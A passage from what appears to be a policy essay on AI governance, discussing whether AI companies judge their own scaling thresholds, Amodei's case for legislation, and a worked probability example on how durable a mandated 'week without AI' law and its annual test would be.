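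A company may also decide for itself whether it has reached one of its own limits. After METR studied Anthropic's research speed, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

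InfoCom reports that Amodei now argues for legislation on the grounds that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Laws are harder to change than company policies, but legislators can repeal them too. If there were a 10% chance each year that the state's legislature would abolish the week without AI, the rule would have a 59% chance of lasting five years. If the auditor also had to agree, and had an independent 10% chance of agreeing each year, the rule would have a 95% chance of lasting that long. The second figure would probably be lower in practice, because five years of good service from the AI would reassure both the auditor and the legislators.

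The state could also delay any repeal until after the next election, so that new officials have a chance to stop it. By the fifth year, staff would have cost $30 million and the annual test might never have revealed a fault in the AI, so someone would probably propose abolishing the test. The law should therefore state from the start that the test is meant to check whether people can still do the work.
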